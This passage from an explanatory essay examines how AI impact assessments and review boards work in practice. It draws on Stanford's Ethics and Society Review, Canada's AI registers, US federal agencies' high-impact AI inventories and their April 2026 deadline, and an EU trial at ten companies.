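They also worked with each participant separately, and the developers did not have to answer the criticism or revise their plans. The experiment therefore supports giving non-technical reviewers a clearer account of the plan, but it cannot show that their objections would change the plan. The tool also starts late for an up-front review, because the developer begins by naming the problem that "your intended AI solution" will address. A city that began with this form would probably never consider a web page that shows the progress of a claim instead.

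Passing on information is even harder between companies. Deng, Balayn and colleagues describe an "accountability horizon", a point beyond which an organisation can no longer see who made a decision about its system or why. A team that builds an application may know little about how the model's maker designed it, which adds to the gaps that NIST identified. Privacy rules can also get in the way. In every healthcare study that Deng, Balayn and colleagues reviewed, developers had difficulty sharing data with the clinicians who might have spotted problems. The invented city should question the supplier before signing a contract, when the supplier has the strongest reason to answer.

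### Who can stop a project

Researchers have proposed algorithm review boards modelled on the committees that approve experiments on people, and some companies have set them up. Deng, Balayn and colleagues found that such boards are fairly rare and often lack clear authority or resources.

Reviewers have more influence when they control something the team needs. In 2020, a group at Stanford University started the Ethics and Society Review, which researchers had to complete before they could receive money from participating grant programmes. The researchers described the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them, and a panel of academics responded.

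In a 2021 evaluation by the programme's founders, 58% of the researchers surveyed felt the review had influenced the design of their project. The survey was small, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 37% to 77%. The founders wanted their programme to succeed, and researchers who depended on the grants may have wanted to sound cooperative. "Influenced" could also mean anything from a new research question to an extra paragraph. Even so, this is one of the few figures for how often a review changed projects at the planning stage, though the projects were academic research rather than products.

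The best company example comes from a 2021 Reuters report that Google's cloud business had turned down a financial firm that wanted AI to help decide whom to lend to. After weeks of discussion, Google had decided that the system might perpetuate racial and gender bias. Google reviewed the project before building anything, and gave up a paying customer as a result. But the account came from interviews with the heads of AI ethics at large technology companies, who had every reason to mention the refusals they were proud of. To judge the whole process, outsiders would need to know how many proposals Google had considered, and how many it had changed, refused or approved unaltered.

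### What Canada's registers leave out

Canadian federal departments have to publish their algorithmic impact assessments. The public register had 18 in April 2024, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*. Researchers who compiled their own list of 303 automated tools found published government assessments for only 4%.

In November 2025 the government released a broader register of 409 AI systems at 42 of the more than 200 federal organisations. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) examined the full register in *Bureaucratic Silences* and found few completed impact assessments among the systems.

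The directive covers only systems involved in administrative decisions about people, and about 86% of the registered systems are for government employees, so it would be wrong to conclude that departments are breaking the rules in hundreds of cases. A tool that translates internal emails, for example, would not need an assessment. But some internal tools are used in decisions about the public, such as one that picks out "essential details" for officers who review employers' applications to hire foreign workers. The information Das and colleagues list for each entry does not include whether the directive applies, so nobody can calculate a compliance rate from it.

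The register also omits much of what a reviewer would want to know. Nearly a quarter of the entries do not specify what data the system uses. Many describe gains in speed or efficiency without mentioning possible errors, and few explain how staff learn to interpret the results. Chinook, a well-known tool for processing visa applications, does not appear under that name. Some of these gaps may come from how the register was compiled. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes it as an early version for gathering feedback, assembled from existing documents.

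About 44% of the systems, or 180, were still in development. A review could change these most easily, and a tenants' group or a journalist could ask about them before launch. Their questions would be more likely to influence the outcome if each entry also gave the need for the system, the alternatives considered and the main risks.

The quality of an assessment also depends on who completes it. World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that IT departments often ran the early Canadian assessments, and that people familiar with the process thought the results improved when legal experts and specialists in the relevant service took part. Nearly half of the published assessments concerned systems at the immigration department, so much of what the public knows about the process comes from one department.

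### What US agencies did at their deadline

US federal agencies must do an impact assessment only for "high-impact" uses of AI, so they can avoid one by deciding that a use does not qualify. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* counted more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in 2025, 69% more than in 2024. GovExec (2026) reported that agencies labelled 445 uses high-impact, 215 of them at Veterans Affairs. The 445 make up about 12% of all uses, down from roughly 16% with equivalent labels in 2024. This fall does not prove that agencies are evading the rules, because the new uses may mostly be routine office tasks and some agencies left out the category.

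The low count at the Department of Health and Human Services is harder to explain. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* found that the department labelled two of its nearly 450 AI uses high impact. The share was 23% at Homeland Security, 36% at Justice and 59% at Veterans Affairs. At Homeland Security's rate, the health department would have labelled about 100 uses high impact.

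The health department presumed that 13 other uses were high-impact and then decided that they were not. One is a tool that checks information about children whom officials have separated from their parents. The department had labelled it "safety-impacting" a year earlier, but now reasoned that it only extracts data and is not a principal basis for decisions. The department also plans to have generative AI do the first round of scoring on essays for health-service scholarships, and did not presume that this use was high-impact. A low score in that round might well affect whether an applicant gets a scholarship.

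Job applicants may be in a similar position. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), the government's personnel agency has advised that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably does not need the additional scrutiny.

Federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the requirements for their high-impact AI uses or end those uses. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and read their updated inventories for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

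| Agency | What it did or reported | What remained undone or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | Paused or ended uses that fell short | How many there were |
| Veterans Affairs | Retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to an earlier stage; completed the required entries for 90 in use | Whether a review had found anything wrong with the four |
| State | Retired one high-impact use that had been in a pilot | Why its spokesperson said that it had decommissioned none; how people could appeal in two other uses |
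| NASA | Removed uses that fell short | An independent review of its one high-impact use |
| Energy | Relabelled two uses, both involving Microsoft's Copilot, as not high-impact | Why; it did not comment |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact | Some requirements for its one high-impact use |

At least five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, neither replied nor had posted an updated inventory.

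This is the clearest public evidence that organisations stopped using some AI because they were required to assess it. Where numbers are available, agencies retired or pulled back five uses and relabelled three. But most of the information comes from the agencies themselves, which wanted to appear compliant. An agency can also retire a tool because nobody uses it or the paperwork is too much trouble, rather than because a reviewer identified a harm. The five uses had already reached a pilot or full deployment, so this is weaker evidence about reviews done before building starts.

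### A trial at ten European companies

The EU's requirement for fundamental rights impact assessments does not begin until December 2027, so there is no compliance to measure yet, but an earlier trial gives some idea of what to expect. *AI Impact Assessment* (Andrade and Kontschieder, 2021) describes how ten companies, most of them European, tried out an invented law on automated decisions in late 2020. Each company assessed one of its own applications using only the text of the law, then received a playbook with step-by-step instructions and examples of values, harms and remedies.

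With only the law to guide them, most companies looked for faults in how the system was built or how well it worked, such as biased data. They paid less attention to what could happen to people when the system worked as designed, such as losing control over a decision or relying too much on the system. Many also did not rate how serious each risk was or judge how much would remain after their remedies. Only half felt confident that they could comply using the legal text alone.

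After reading the playbook, all ten said they would change their assessment. This fits Johnson and Heidari's finding that students' concerns often matched the questions on their forms, and it is a good reason to take the Commission's draft template seriously. But the trial did not follow any products, so it does not show whether a longer assessment makes a product safer.

Facebook started and supported the programme behind the trial, and expected to be subject to whatever law the EU passed. The report recommends that companies use a flexible procedure to identify their own risks, and opposes rigid categories based on industry. A large company facing regulation would probably prefer that approach anyway. The finding that companies overlooked wider harms is more credible because it does not help Facebook's case for letting companies identify their own risks.

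### Are the assessments just paperwork?

In several of the studies that Deng, Balayn and colleagues reviewed, practitioners who carry out assessments feared that a lack of time and staff was turning their work into box-ticking. The sociologist Lauren Edelman documented a similar pattern outside AI among US employers responding to anti-discrimination laws. The employers created personnel offices and procedures, which courts came to accept as evidence of fair treatment even when little had changed for workers. A completed AI assessment could likewise protect the organisation that wrote it better than the people it describes.

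Defenders of assessments reply that outsiders can check a written answer. Because the US health department's inventories for both years were public, journalists could report that it had dropped its earlier risk labels. Critics could also read its two-sentence reason and argue that the department had misapplied the definition. If officials had made the same decision in a meeting, outsiders would probably never have known.

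This defence works only if outsiders can see the answers and learn something from them. FedScoop reported that the US Labor Department keeps its impact assessment form in a "secure repository", which may help its own staff but not the public. Although a 2022 law requires an inventory every year, the Small Business Administration did not publish one until March 2026, FedScoop reported separately.

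A published record can also be complete but uninformative. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found the required information in the Department of Homeland Security's January 2026 AI inventory. But EconoTimes points out in *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) that the entries reveal little about how well the immigration enforcement tools perform. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) that the department has not met even the government's minimal standards.

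A revealing record may have no effect if the organisation can exempt itself from its own rules. In October 2026, Homeland Security adopted a policy that lets its chief AI officer waive any of its AI requirements, including the bans on particular uses, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026). The health department did not answer FedScoop's questions about its labels. Publicity made the health department's decisions easier to criticise, but there is no sign that the department reversed them as a result.

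On this evidence, the criticism that reviews are only paperwork is too sweeping, because some agencies withdrew systems when a deadline forced them to choose. The criticism is much more convincing where the same organisation writes the assessment, decides whether it is good enough and keeps it private. Written answers make accountability possible only if, as Metcalf and colleagues argued, an outsider can demand changes.

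Deng, Balayn and colleagues suggest that regulators ask organisations to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they identified. The invented city could do this voluntarily by adding four columns to its list of risks: who made the decision, what changed, when it changed and how the city will check that the change worked. For wrong appeal deadlines, the entry might read: "Head of benefits; fixed text replaces generated answers; before the pilot; officer tests 50 questions a month." The city could publish the list and let a local advice centre put any risk the city has not addressed on the council's agenda. If the list showed no change for 19 of its 20 risks, residents would have good reason to dismiss the review as paperwork.
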